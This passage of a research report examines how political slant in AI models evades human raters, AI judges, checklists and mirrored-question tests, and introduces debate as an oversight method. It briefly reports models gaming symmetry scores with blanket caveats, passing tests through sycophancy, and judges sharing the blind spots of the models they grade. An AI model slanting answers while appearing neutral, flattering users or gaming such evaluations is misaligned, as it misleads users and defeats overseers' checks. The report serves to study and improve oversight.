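Raters who haven't used the slanted model would remove the drift in the table above, but the slanted answers would still win the original 60% of the time, because these raters would also miss the slant and find those answers clearer. Such raters are also getting hard to find, and even people who avoid chatbots read web pages that chatbots wrote.

A developer could keep an archive of votes collected before people used the model and train on it alongside new ones. The model could not have influenced those old votes. But the archive would preserve whatever its raters overlooked at the time, and it would contain little about new disputes.

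Outside evidence can do more, because it can reintroduce arguments that people in the loop no longer hear. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which simulated users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. They trained an image generator only on pictures that these users had picked. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, cat pictures came to dominate instead. When 90% of each round's training pictures came from a balanced outside collection, the mix of generated pictures stayed close to even, whatever the users' initial taste.

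Ninety per cent is a lot, but in another run a carefully chosen third was enough to keep four less favoured categories above 8% each. For rent control, the equivalent would be answers written without a chatbot's help by people who know the arguments on each side.

People may use only one model and so miss arguments that competing models with different leans could offer. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, and 71% of people returned to a model they had preferred before. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. After training, the two models in each pair gave different answers to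 between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model.

Competition could therefore replace one feedback loop with two. In a smaller test, drawing both models' feedback from the whole population cut their disagreements from 32% to 4%. But mixing the feedback wouldn't restore an argument that both parties overlook. Törnberg and colleagues also haven't shown that users would notice the differences that training creates between the models and choose accordingly.

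Warnings might reduce how much a model's slant influences its users. Glickman and Sharot suggested testing them, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation gave some protection. However, the chatbots in that research were trying to change people's minds, and resisting that is a different task from resisting slant in a summary that looks neutral.

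### What a longitudinal test would measure

Researchers could extend Velez and colleagues' experiment to cover the whole loop by randomly assigning raters to use a slanted model, a balanced one or none for several weeks. Before and after, every rater would give their views on the disputed topics and judge the same set of mixed pairs, without knowing which answers were slanted. The group without a model would show how much the news had changed raters' views.

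The researchers would then train copies of one original model on each group's votes and count the slanted answers each copy gives to a fixed list of questions. New raters would use those copies, and the process would repeat. Each round would need two versions, one that restarts from the original model and one that continues from the previous round's model, to separate changes in the raters from the effect of repeated training. Two rounds wouldn't be enough to distinguish steady growth from a rise that soon levels off, so the test would need at least three. Some raters should also stop using the model and judge the pairs again a month later, to see whether the change in their judgments lasts.

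If the slanted model moved raters' choices by one percentage point, from 50% to 51%, the test would need about 39,000 independent votes in each group to detect the shift reliably. In practice it would need more, because one person's votes resemble each other. At β = 10, even a shift this small would raise the share of slanted answers from 30% to 39%.

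## Can AI judges catch the slant that people miss?

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares other models' answers. It doesn't face a hurried rater's time pressure, and its training data probably included more about rent control than the rater has read. But in the published tests, AI judges are much better at detecting content that shouldn't be in a text than content that is missing. They find more omissions when given a list of what the text should include, though they still miss most of them.

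### Why developers use AI judges

Unlike a reward model, an AI judge does not have to be trained on raters' choices. A developer gives it written instructions, such as "mark down any answer that omits a major argument", and it applies them to as many answers as the developer can pay for. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that language models now commonly grade outputs, supply feedback and supervise other models.

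AI judges are appealing largely because they are cheap and fast. In the study of medical notes below, the judge that caught the most omissions cost under five cents a note. An AI judge can also read a long set of guidelines before judging each answer, which a contractor who has only three minutes will not do.

Developers can use an AI judge's verdicts in place of raters' votes or show them to raters as advice. Advice won't help raters if the judge misses the same slant they do, and it could make them less accurate, since people tend to follow a model's suggestions.

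### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, an early test, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) made omissions about as easy to find as possible. They gave 14 language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of the lines it named that were really missing.

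The best model at finding deletions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, with 95% on number sequences but only 31% on code. Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted. On poems, they scored nearly 99.5% at this, compared with between 30% and 74% at finding deleted lines.

The researchers think language models miss deleted lines because they work by attending to pieces of text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, performance rose by 35.7% on average. A developer can't do this for slant, because they would have to find the omission before they could mark it.

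### Missing facts in medical notes

AI programs now draft doctors' notes from recordings of consultations, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested these checks with 500 pairs of notes that differed only by one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

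The AI judge was tested in eight versions. Some checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked that nothing important was missing. They also differed in whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the flawed note below its correct counterpart 79–94% of the time. For omissions, they did so 50–63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

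None of the eight versions of the judge was usable for checking individual notes. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones. Two versions that looked for omissions and gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the perfect ones. Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing.

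On a subset of the notes, more room to reason raised one judge's success at ranking omission pairs from 57% to 67%. Judges also got better at spotting additions, so the gap between additions and omissions grew. A Gemini-based judge showed the same imbalance, although one version flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and less than 4% of perfect ones.

Human reviewers may not share this imbalance. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. Unlike these doctors, a preference rater reading about rent control may not know what the text should contain.

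### What restored detection

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had models check for specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note and grades how much each one matters. A judge then checks the note for each fact separately, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. Another method puts a similar procedure into a single prompt and gives the model room to reason.

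| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Perfect notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, with each fact checked in turn | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts, then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the method that caught the most missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. It did better on critical omissions, catching 59% of them.

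Giving an ordinary judge a ready-made list of facts raised its success at ranking pairs from 57% to 63%. Asking for a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact raised it to 79%, so most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts. Averaging those verdicts lost much of this benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. Perfect notes averaged 95.3% coverage and flawed ones 92.9%.

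A judge too weak to flag individual answers could still affect training, which magnifies small average differences. If a judge preferred the complete answer in 63% of otherwise identical pairs, the complete answer's score would be about 0.53 points higher. That would more than offset the 0.405 points that slanted answers gained for clarity in the earlier example. At 55%, it would be only 0.2 points higher, so training would still favour slant. But these medical judges had a transcript to check answers against, and a judge of political answers has no comparable record.

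### When the judge has to think of what is missing

Without a transcript, the judge has to think of the missing argument itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a task closer to this. Each model saw a list of words that were supposed to share a meaning and had to correct any errors. Some lists were already correct, some contained two wrong words, and some were missing two right ones. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the "B" in their names stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of size.

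| Model | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Needless additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the missing words partly because it suggested so many words. Some of the additions counted as needless may have been real synonyms, since the reference dictionary is incomplete.

To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 lists of words that were supposed to meet a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and showed it all 15 candidates. It found 64% of the missing words but also added words to 54% of the lists that were already correct, a difference that could be due to chance. It caught 94% of the wrongly included words and removed words from 64% of the correct lists, so it clearly detected some of these errors.

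GPT-5.1 is far more capable than the Qwen models, so general ability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. But all the models in these studies were available by August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Do AI judges recognise political slant?

No published study seems to have deleted arguments from political answers and counted how many omissions an AI judge caught. The closest, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides. One item described a minimum-wage rise after which low-paid workers earned 20% more and 12% of small businesses reported moving operations elsewhere.

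Three AI judges were given the news item, which served as a very short checklist, and marked whether each answer gave one side's facts or arguments and left out the other's. By majority vote, they flagged 9% of answers when the user revealed nothing about themselves and 28% when the user had argued for one side. But nobody knows how many omissions the judges missed, because the researchers compared only the judges' left–right scores with human ratings, not these flags.

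A safeguard against false alarms can also make omissions harder to catch. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) combined several AI agents into a detector that classified news sentences as biased or neutral almost as well as the best specially trained model. To guard against invented evidence, the detector ignored any claim of bias that didn't quote the text, but an omission leaves nothing to quote. The detector also read one sentence at a time, which makes omissions hard for anyone to see.

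AI judges can also disagree with people about slant in what a text includes. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), Banik, Rahman and colleagues labelled about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict for bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human annotators scored 0.65–0.68 for agreement with one another. GPT-5 scored 0.34 for agreement with their final labels, though its score rose when it was given written definitions of the labels.

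The models in that study relied heavily on emotional wording and confused a quoted person's view with the author's. They might therefore miss the slant in a case like the zoning conversation in Fisher's experiment, in which the chatbot kept a calm tone and attributed every objection to "some" or "opponents". But the human labels are open to dispute, since three researchers decided what counted as neutral coverage of a war.

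Some models also label strong positions as neutral. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three 7B models label 280 tweets about abortion. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion, but the models labelled only between 28% and 44% that way and labelled too many as neutral. Adding instructions about safety and fairness reduced the share one model labelled as against abortion from 44% to 37%. These models are small and tweets differ from chatbot answers, but a judge with this tendency could rate an openly slanted answer as balanced.

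### Judges that share the model's lean

An AI judge may overlook a slant because it would have written the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges' scores for 39 models on difficult exam questions and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this can happen because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks it as correct. Some judges inflated scores especially for models from their own company. Neither result concerns politics, but models that learned from similar text could easily share a tendency to leave out housing allowances.

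Using judges from several companies may not help much. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges to span the political range it had observed among models, from Grok 4.1 on the right to GPT-4.1 mini on the left. They agreed closely, at 0.84–0.91, yet they didn't score a deliberately balanced answer as centred. Either the judges shared a lean or the answer wasn't quite balanced, and their agreement doesn't show which. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made many of the same mistakes, and that more expensive versions did too.

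Researchers have tried various safeguards. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used judges from China, the European Union and the United States, none made by the developer of a model under test. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies international conflicts, hid the countries' names from its judges to check whether the names affected the verdicts. This is harder to do for policy, because a judge can't assess an answer about rent control if the topic is hidden.

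The question the judge is given also matters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the judge decided whether a particular user would feel that the whole answer represented their view. This often favoured one-sided answers, since a supporter of rent control won't feel represented by a paragraph about its drawbacks. The paper instead used a test of whether the answer included the user's view somewhere, which rewards covering several views.

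Asking for neutrality is different from asking for completeness. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which covering more viewpoints was associated with somewhat lower scores for political neutrality.

### Giving the judge a checklist

The medical study suggests giving a judge of political answers a list of what a full answer should contain and asking about each item separately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a similar measure, coverage, as the share of the viewpoints people actually hold that a model's answer includes:

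coverage = number of listed viewpoints in the answer / number of viewpoints on the list

Here is how the two rent-control answers would do on a short invented checklist:

| Point | Balanced answer | Slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants in controlled flats pay less | Yes | Only in a complaint about "cheap flats" |
| They are more likely to stay in their homes | Yes | Only in a complaint that they "hang on" |
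| Landlords may sell or convert flats | Yes | Yes |
| Landlords may spend less on upkeep | Yes | Yes |
| Many economists doubt it makes a city cheaper | Yes | Yes |
| Housing allowances are an alternative | No | No |

A strict judge would give the balanced answer five points out of six and the slanted answer three. A lenient judge would give both five, because the slanted answer mentions that established tenants have cheap flats and keep them, though only as a grievance. The medical judges had a similar weakness. When the note restated a deleted fact elsewhere, the single-prompt method caught only 4 of 57 omissions, and the method with a separate list caught none.

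Stricter wording would help, for example asking whether the answer presents lower rents as a benefit to tenants. The medical results also suggest flagging an answer that omits any one major argument, rather than averaging scores across the whole list. But a checklist can't easily catch slant that comes from the order of arguments, loaded phrases or uneven caveats. It could also encourage answers that mention every argument on the list, however weak. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore recommends also checking whether viewpoints are valid and counting paraphrases of the same viewpoint once.

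### Who writes the checklist?

Another language model is the cheapest option for writing down the facts, and whether that works probably depends on what it has to read. In Fox and colleagues' study, a model given transcripts of consultations extracted 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had written down for them.

Models are less reliable when they have to fill a list from memory. Chen and colleagues examined 43,227 scored items from a working system in which models had written the answer keys, and found that omissions outnumbered other errors in the keys by about ten to one. Having another model review the keys is unlikely to fix this, because reviewers tend to remove wrong entries without adding the missing ones.

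Reasoning helps in some cases. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 could list nearly all the words that fit a simple rule. Reasoning also helped Claude a lot, but not GPT-5.1, when they had to write tests for computer programs, which requires working out from a description what a program should do. No simple rule generates the arguments about rent control, so a model writing that checklist from memory might leave out the same arguments as the model it is checking.

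A developer could instead have a model extract arguments from documents by tenants' groups, landlords and economists, but someone would still have to choose the documents. Letting the judge search the web may not be enough, since *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models need selected material even when they can reason and search.

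The list could also come from the public. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts opinions from ordinary crowd discussions, groups similar ones and has a model check which groups an answer covers. This makes the list independent of the model that wrote the answer, but a crowd can overlook housing allowances too. It can also make popular arguments that the evidence doesn't support, so someone with relevant knowledge should review the list.

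This would be too much work for every question, but a developer could reuse one list for thousands of answers on a common topic. The developer could also publish the list, so that a tenants' group or an economist could point out that housing allowances were missing. They can't do that when the omission is hidden in a reward model's scores.

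## Do mirrored questions expose slant that a single answer hides?

Mirrored questions require less knowledge than a checklist, which only works if somebody knows which arguments belong on it. A tester sends a model two requests that are alike except that the political sides are swapped, then compares the answers. Each answer may look reasonable alone, but if the model hedges only one, the difference reveals a lean. Phan and colleagues argue that covert bias often works through techniques that are each defensible and form a pattern only across many answers.

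### Rent control in the mirror

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a short paragraph on why a city should adopt rent control, and another asks why it shouldn't. Here is an invented answer to the first request:

> Supporters argue that rent control can help tenants stay in their homes. It may also ease pressure on some household budgets. However, many economists doubt that it makes housing cheaper across a whole city, and some landlords respond by selling their flats. A city should weigh these risks carefully before going ahead.

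And to the second:

> Rent control leaves fewer flats for people who are still looking. Landlords respond by selling or converting flats and spending less on upkeep. This hurts newcomers, while established tenants keep their cheap flats. A city that wants lower rents should allow more building.

| | Case for rent control | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the argument | "Supporters" | The chatbot itself |
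| Hedges on the requested case | "can", "may", "some" | None |
| Sentences that help the other side | Two of four | None of four |
| Last sentence | A warning | A recommendation |

Someone who saw only the first answer might think the chatbot was being careful, and someone who saw only the second might think it had done what the user asked. A rater who compares the two can see, without knowing anything about housing, that the chatbot spends half of its case for rent control arguing against the policy.

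Comparing the answers to two mirrored questions doesn't show which answer is slanted. A developer could fix the imbalance by adding caveats to the second answer or by removing them from the first. The comparison also doesn't show how the model would answer an open question. A model could argue both sides equally well on request and still leave out the tenants' case when a user asks whether the city should adopt rent control.

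The mirrored answers can still help check the open one. If the model mentions tenants' security when asked for the case in favour but not when asked the open question, it had the argument available and left it out. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) quantified a similar idea. They had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then trained a simple classifier to tell each model's "for" passages from its "against" passages, and used it to locate the neutral ones between the two.

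For single passages, these positions matched human ratings only loosely, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, while people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.64. Averages for a whole topic matched better, at 0.51 to 0.77. One reason is that 88% of the variation came from differences between requests with the same model, language and topic, such as whether the prompt asked for a news article. A tester therefore needs many mirrored pairs, because the wording could easily cause a gap in one pair.

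### Fifty pairs of topics

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, built their test from 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In separate requests, they asked each model to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, with five phrasings of each request. This gives 1,000 pairs of requests per model.

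In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and Islam. For Christianity, it gave a long list of harms and attributed them to the religion, its institutions and its teachings. For Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" and attributed harms to certain governments, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations. Each answer is defensible on its own, and neither contains a claim that one religion is better.

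An AI judge compares the two answers using a list of 38 techniques in seven categories. These are the categories, each with one of its techniques applied to rent control:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Listing the costs of rent control and ignoring its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | Burying tenants' security in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | Landlords "note" things, but tenants' groups "claim" them |
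| Agency and causality | "Rents rose" instead of "landlords raised rents" |
| Sourcing and authority | Calling one side's economist "respected" and the other side's an "activist" |
| Rhetorical deflection | Rebutting a weak version of the tenants' case |
| Epistemic double standards | Demanding proof that rent control works, but not that new building does |

The test produces two percentages, which Phan and colleagues call Sentiment Consistency and Helpfulness Consistency. Sentiment Consistency measures how even the rhetoric is across the two answers. The judge reads both together and marks the difference as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge reads each answer separately and marks how far it does what the user asked.

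A model can easily game either score on its own. One that adds heavy caveats to every answer treats both sides alike but helps neither. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, comes close to this. It scored 48.6% for even rhetoric, higher than any newer commercial model in the study, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that eagerly argues whatever the user wants will score well on helpfulness. Its rhetoric isn't always uneven, though Phan and colleagues expect it to be. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for even rhetoric when the request began "Argue that", but only 18.0% for even rhetoric when it began "Tell me how".

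The helpfulness score also doesn't measure consistency directly, because it averages single answers. A model that helped one side fully and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that gave both sides half-hearted help.

### Training a model to be even

Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. They call the method Political Consistency Training, but the reward never compares two mirrored answers.

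Half of the prompts are questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewards direct answers with specific evidence, whichever side they help. The other half are open requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. Gemini had already written two slanted answers for each topic, one while playing a secret left-wing activist and the other a right-wing one. Its instructions were to look neutral and avoid incorrect claims, so these answers are close to subtle slant as defined here.

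The judge places the trained model's answer on a scale between the two slanted ones, and also marks whether it reaches a real conclusion. The reward is the product of the points for each:

| | Little substance | Some substance, vague conclusion | Real conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| As slanted as Gemini's versions | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the points keeps the model from earning a reward by saying nothing. But a somewhat slanted answer with a firm conclusion earns 6 points, more than the 4 for a balanced answer that ends by calling the issue complex. The balanced rent-control answer ends by saying a lot depends on the design, which a strict judge might call vague.

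Training raised both scores a lot. The last column gives results on a separate mirrored test from Anthropic, which Phan and colleagues also ran:

| Model | Even rhetoric | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
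| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model is less slanted, but not free of slant. If the percentage is a plain rescaling of the judge's marks, where 0 is no bias, 1 is slight and 2 is frequent, then 61.5% corresponds to an average mark of 0.77. The average was 1.58 before training.

AI judges produced all these scores. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for the main results to avoid grading the model with the same judge that trained it, and repeated the test with three other judges. The trained model ranked first with all four, though its score for even rhetoric ranged from 45.2% to 61.5%. The order of some other models depended on the judge. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Grok 4.3 for even rhetoric when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but slightly lower when Gemini was the judge.

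Phan and colleagues report no comparison between any of these judges and human readers. This is a serious gap because AI judges can share blind spots, and nobody knows whether people would find the trained model's answers more balanced. The method also treats the midpoint between the two slanted versions of each topic as balanced. If the right-wing version were milder than the left-wing one, the midpoint would move left, and the model would learn that midpoint. Phan and colleagues used an AI judge to check for lopsided versions too, and they acknowledge that they haven't tried versions that people wrote and labelled.

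### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test in the last column of that table. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

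These scores are far higher than the scores for even rhetoric, including for the same model. Anthropic's grader mainly checks whether both sides got a proper answer, while Phan and colleagues' judge looks for 38 ways of favouring one side. Anthropic notes that adding criteria makes it less likely that any model will pass, and that it chose a middle course. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of answers are free of subtle slant.

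Anthropic indirectly compared AI graders with people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the models are more consistent than people. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who passed that share of pairs at random would agree about 81% of the time. If the human graders saw a similar mix, their 85% agreement is only slightly better than chance, and people may find uneven treatment hard to judge even when they see both answers.

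Graders can also disagree about what "even" means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was neutral and pleasant but didn't do what the user had asked. Amayuelas and colleagues used Anthropic's method on 12,318 pairs and had three AI judges from different developers grade the same pairs. The share rated uneven ranged from 2.8% to 14.1% depending on the judge, but the judges agreed on which topics were worst. Mirrored tests are therefore better for finding weak topics than for measuring how slanted a model is overall.

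Anthropic still uses its test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, with a Claude model as the grader. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to show improvement. The test is also public, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes 3,240 new prompt pairs written in the same style for training. A model trained on such pairs should be tested with a mirrored test of a different design.

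Instructing a model to be even-handed helps less than it seems to, because it can also lower the model's helpfulness score. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, its score for even rhetoric rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. This drop is partly due to different standards for a good answer, since Anthropic tells Claude to end a one-sided piece with opposing views and the helpfulness judge penalises lengthy opposing views.

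OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The versions aren't strict mirrors. For example, on immigration, the mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants at the southern border, and the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. GPT-5 graded each answer separately, from 0 to 1, for five faults. One fault, asymmetric coverage, means stressing one legitimate view or leaving others out, which is very close to slant by omission.

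Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common faults. Bias was low on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity most. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than earlier models'. But the grader saw one answer at a time, so it had to notice missing arguments without a mirrored answer for comparison.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses aren't political, so the rate among political responses must be higher. If one response in 100 were political (an invented figure), that rate could be as high as 1%.

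### When the two sides are not alike

Few topics have a true mirror image. Phan and colleagues pair Planned Parenthood, which runs clinics, with the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun owners. They also pair empathy with logic, and Whole Foods, a supermarket chain, with Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain. A model could fairly describe each half of such a pair differently. Across 50 pairs, some of these mismatches should cancel out, but only if they favour the left about as often as the right.

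Asking for the case for and against a single policy avoids part of this problem. A tester could also write two versions of an invented rent control study, identical except that rents fall in one and rise in the other, and ask the model for the weaknesses of each. A model that found three flaws in one version and none in the other would probably be applying a double standard. Some difference could still be reasonable, since a careful reader is more sceptical of a result that contradicts earlier research.

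A mirrored test can also reward false balance, which is a more serious problem. A model that wrote equally convincing essays for and against the safety of vaccines could get a perfect score for symmetry. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of techniques because it gives a fringe view undeserved legitimacy. They also say that their training targets only issues contested between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone. But their reward is highest midway between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and the truth may lie elsewhere. They make a similar point about policy, saying that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

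Amayuelas and colleagues found that models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, and that every model favoured the same side on these topics. On climate change, this could be slant, or the models could be giving more weight to the side with better evidence. A symmetry score would be the same in both cases, which makes it hard to tell slant from accuracy.

To allow for this, a tester could mark the factual claims in advance, such as whether rent control makes housing cheaper across a city. The tester would let the model's confidence differ on those claims but still expect the same effort and tone for both sides. An expert would be needed only for the factual claims.

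A sycophantic model can also pass a mirrored test. A request for the case in favour of rent control suggests that the user supports it, so a model that tells both supporters and opponents what they want to hear would argue both sides with equal enthusiasm. Sycophancy can also contribute to a gap between two answers, because the model may respond partly to who it thinks is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right when the user was described as a conservative Republican. It tested only six models, so the strength of that link is uncertain. Leaving clues about the user out of the requests, or giving both requests the same invented user, would reduce the problem.

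Mirrored questions, like an ordinary comparison of two answers, can't reveal a view that both answers leave out, such as support for housing allowances. A tester can add a third request for that view, but only if someone thinks of it. Phan and colleagues took their training topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept those that a language model judged to have a clear left–right divide. A test built this way would mostly miss a slant that doesn't follow party lines, such as one towards what large companies prefer.

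All these tests also use single requests. In *PoliticsBench*, models played a character in a political dispute over several turns, and AI judges rated how firmly the models committed to a stance. The average rating rose from 3.1 out of 5 for a direct question to 4.5 during the role-play. A model that looks even-handed in its first reply may not stay that way as a conversation goes on.

### Showing raters both sides

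Developers could bring mirrored answers into preference training without replacing the raters. The simplest way would be to keep the usual comparison between two candidate answers and show the model's answer to the mirrored request beside them. A rater choosing between two cases for rent control would also see the model's blunt case against it, and would pick the candidate that argues its side just as bluntly.

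Showing raters a mirrored answer could make a large difference even if it helped only some of them, because training starts to reduce a slant once enough raters notice it. No published study seems to have measured how much this would help working raters, and the 85% agreement between Anthropic's human graders is a reason not to expect too much.

Alternatively, raters could compare whole pairs and choose the pair that treats the two sides more evenly. The reward would also have to include helpfulness, because otherwise two refusals would beat any uneven pair of answers. Suppose a full answer earns 2 points, a hedged answer 1 and a refusal 0, and the developer subtracts k points for each point of difference within the pair. A hedged case for rent control and a full case against it earn 3 − k together, and two hedged answers earn 2. If k is greater than 1, the model earns more by weakening its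 full answer to a hedged one. Two full answers would earn 4, but if the model rarely writes a full case for rent control, training might never reinforce that pair.

Comparing paired answers also requires a reward model that takes both as input, since an ordinary one scores each answer separately. Such comparisons may not be necessary, because Phan and colleagues rewarded single answers and the model they trained still improved on mirrored tests.

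A developer could also use mirrored pairs to check the raters. An editor would write a case for rent control and a case against it, with the same length, tone and number of caveats, and each rater would score both. A rater who complained about the caveats in only one case would be showing a political preference, and the developer could identify these raters before training on their scores.

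## Do debate and counterarguments help a judge see past slant?

A checklist or an extra mirrored request can reveal that an answer leaves out housing allowances, but only if somebody thinks of housing allowances. An opposing AI system might point out such omissions. Suppose one system writes the slanted rent-control answer, and another is rewarded for persuading the rater that the answer is bad. The second system then has an incentive to point out that the answer doesn't mention that tenants in controlled flats pay less and tend to stay in their homes. Checking that specific complaint is much easier for the rater than noticing the omission unaided.

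Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who can be a person or another model. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues one side. On questions with a right answer, debate has mostly helped human judges more than consultancy has, especially when the debaters knew things that the judge didn't. Results for AI judges are mixed. No published experiment seems to have planted subtle slant and checked whether an opponent helps raters reject it.

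### When rivals reveal what they know

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its economic model, the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them, because the information they provide is verifiable. Subtle slant also works by omitting facts, without inventing any.

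Whether competition is enough depends on who is listening and what the parties want:

- A decision-maker who knows the subject, understands the parties' aims and reasons carefully may not need competition at all. Such a person can work out what silence means, like the ideal buyer facing a silent seller.
- If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough.
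- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. This also holds if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

Many raters are poorly informed about rent control, so what they learn from a debate about it depends a lot on how opposed the parties are. Suppose a tenants' organiser and a landlords' lobbyist both know the same ten facts. If every fact helps one of them and hurts the other, the rater will hear all ten. But suppose one fact is that housing allowances would help poor tenants more cheaply than rent control. The organiser wants rent control, and the lobbyist's members would have to pay for the allowances through a property tax, so neither has a reason to mention them.

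*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers parties who can misreport information at some loss to themselves. It singles out consulting parties with opposed interests in public, one after another, as efficient, robust to collusion and as simple as possible. But opposed interests only give the parties a reason to share what they know. Two language models may still both fail to think of a relevant point, such as housing allowances.

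### How the debate game works

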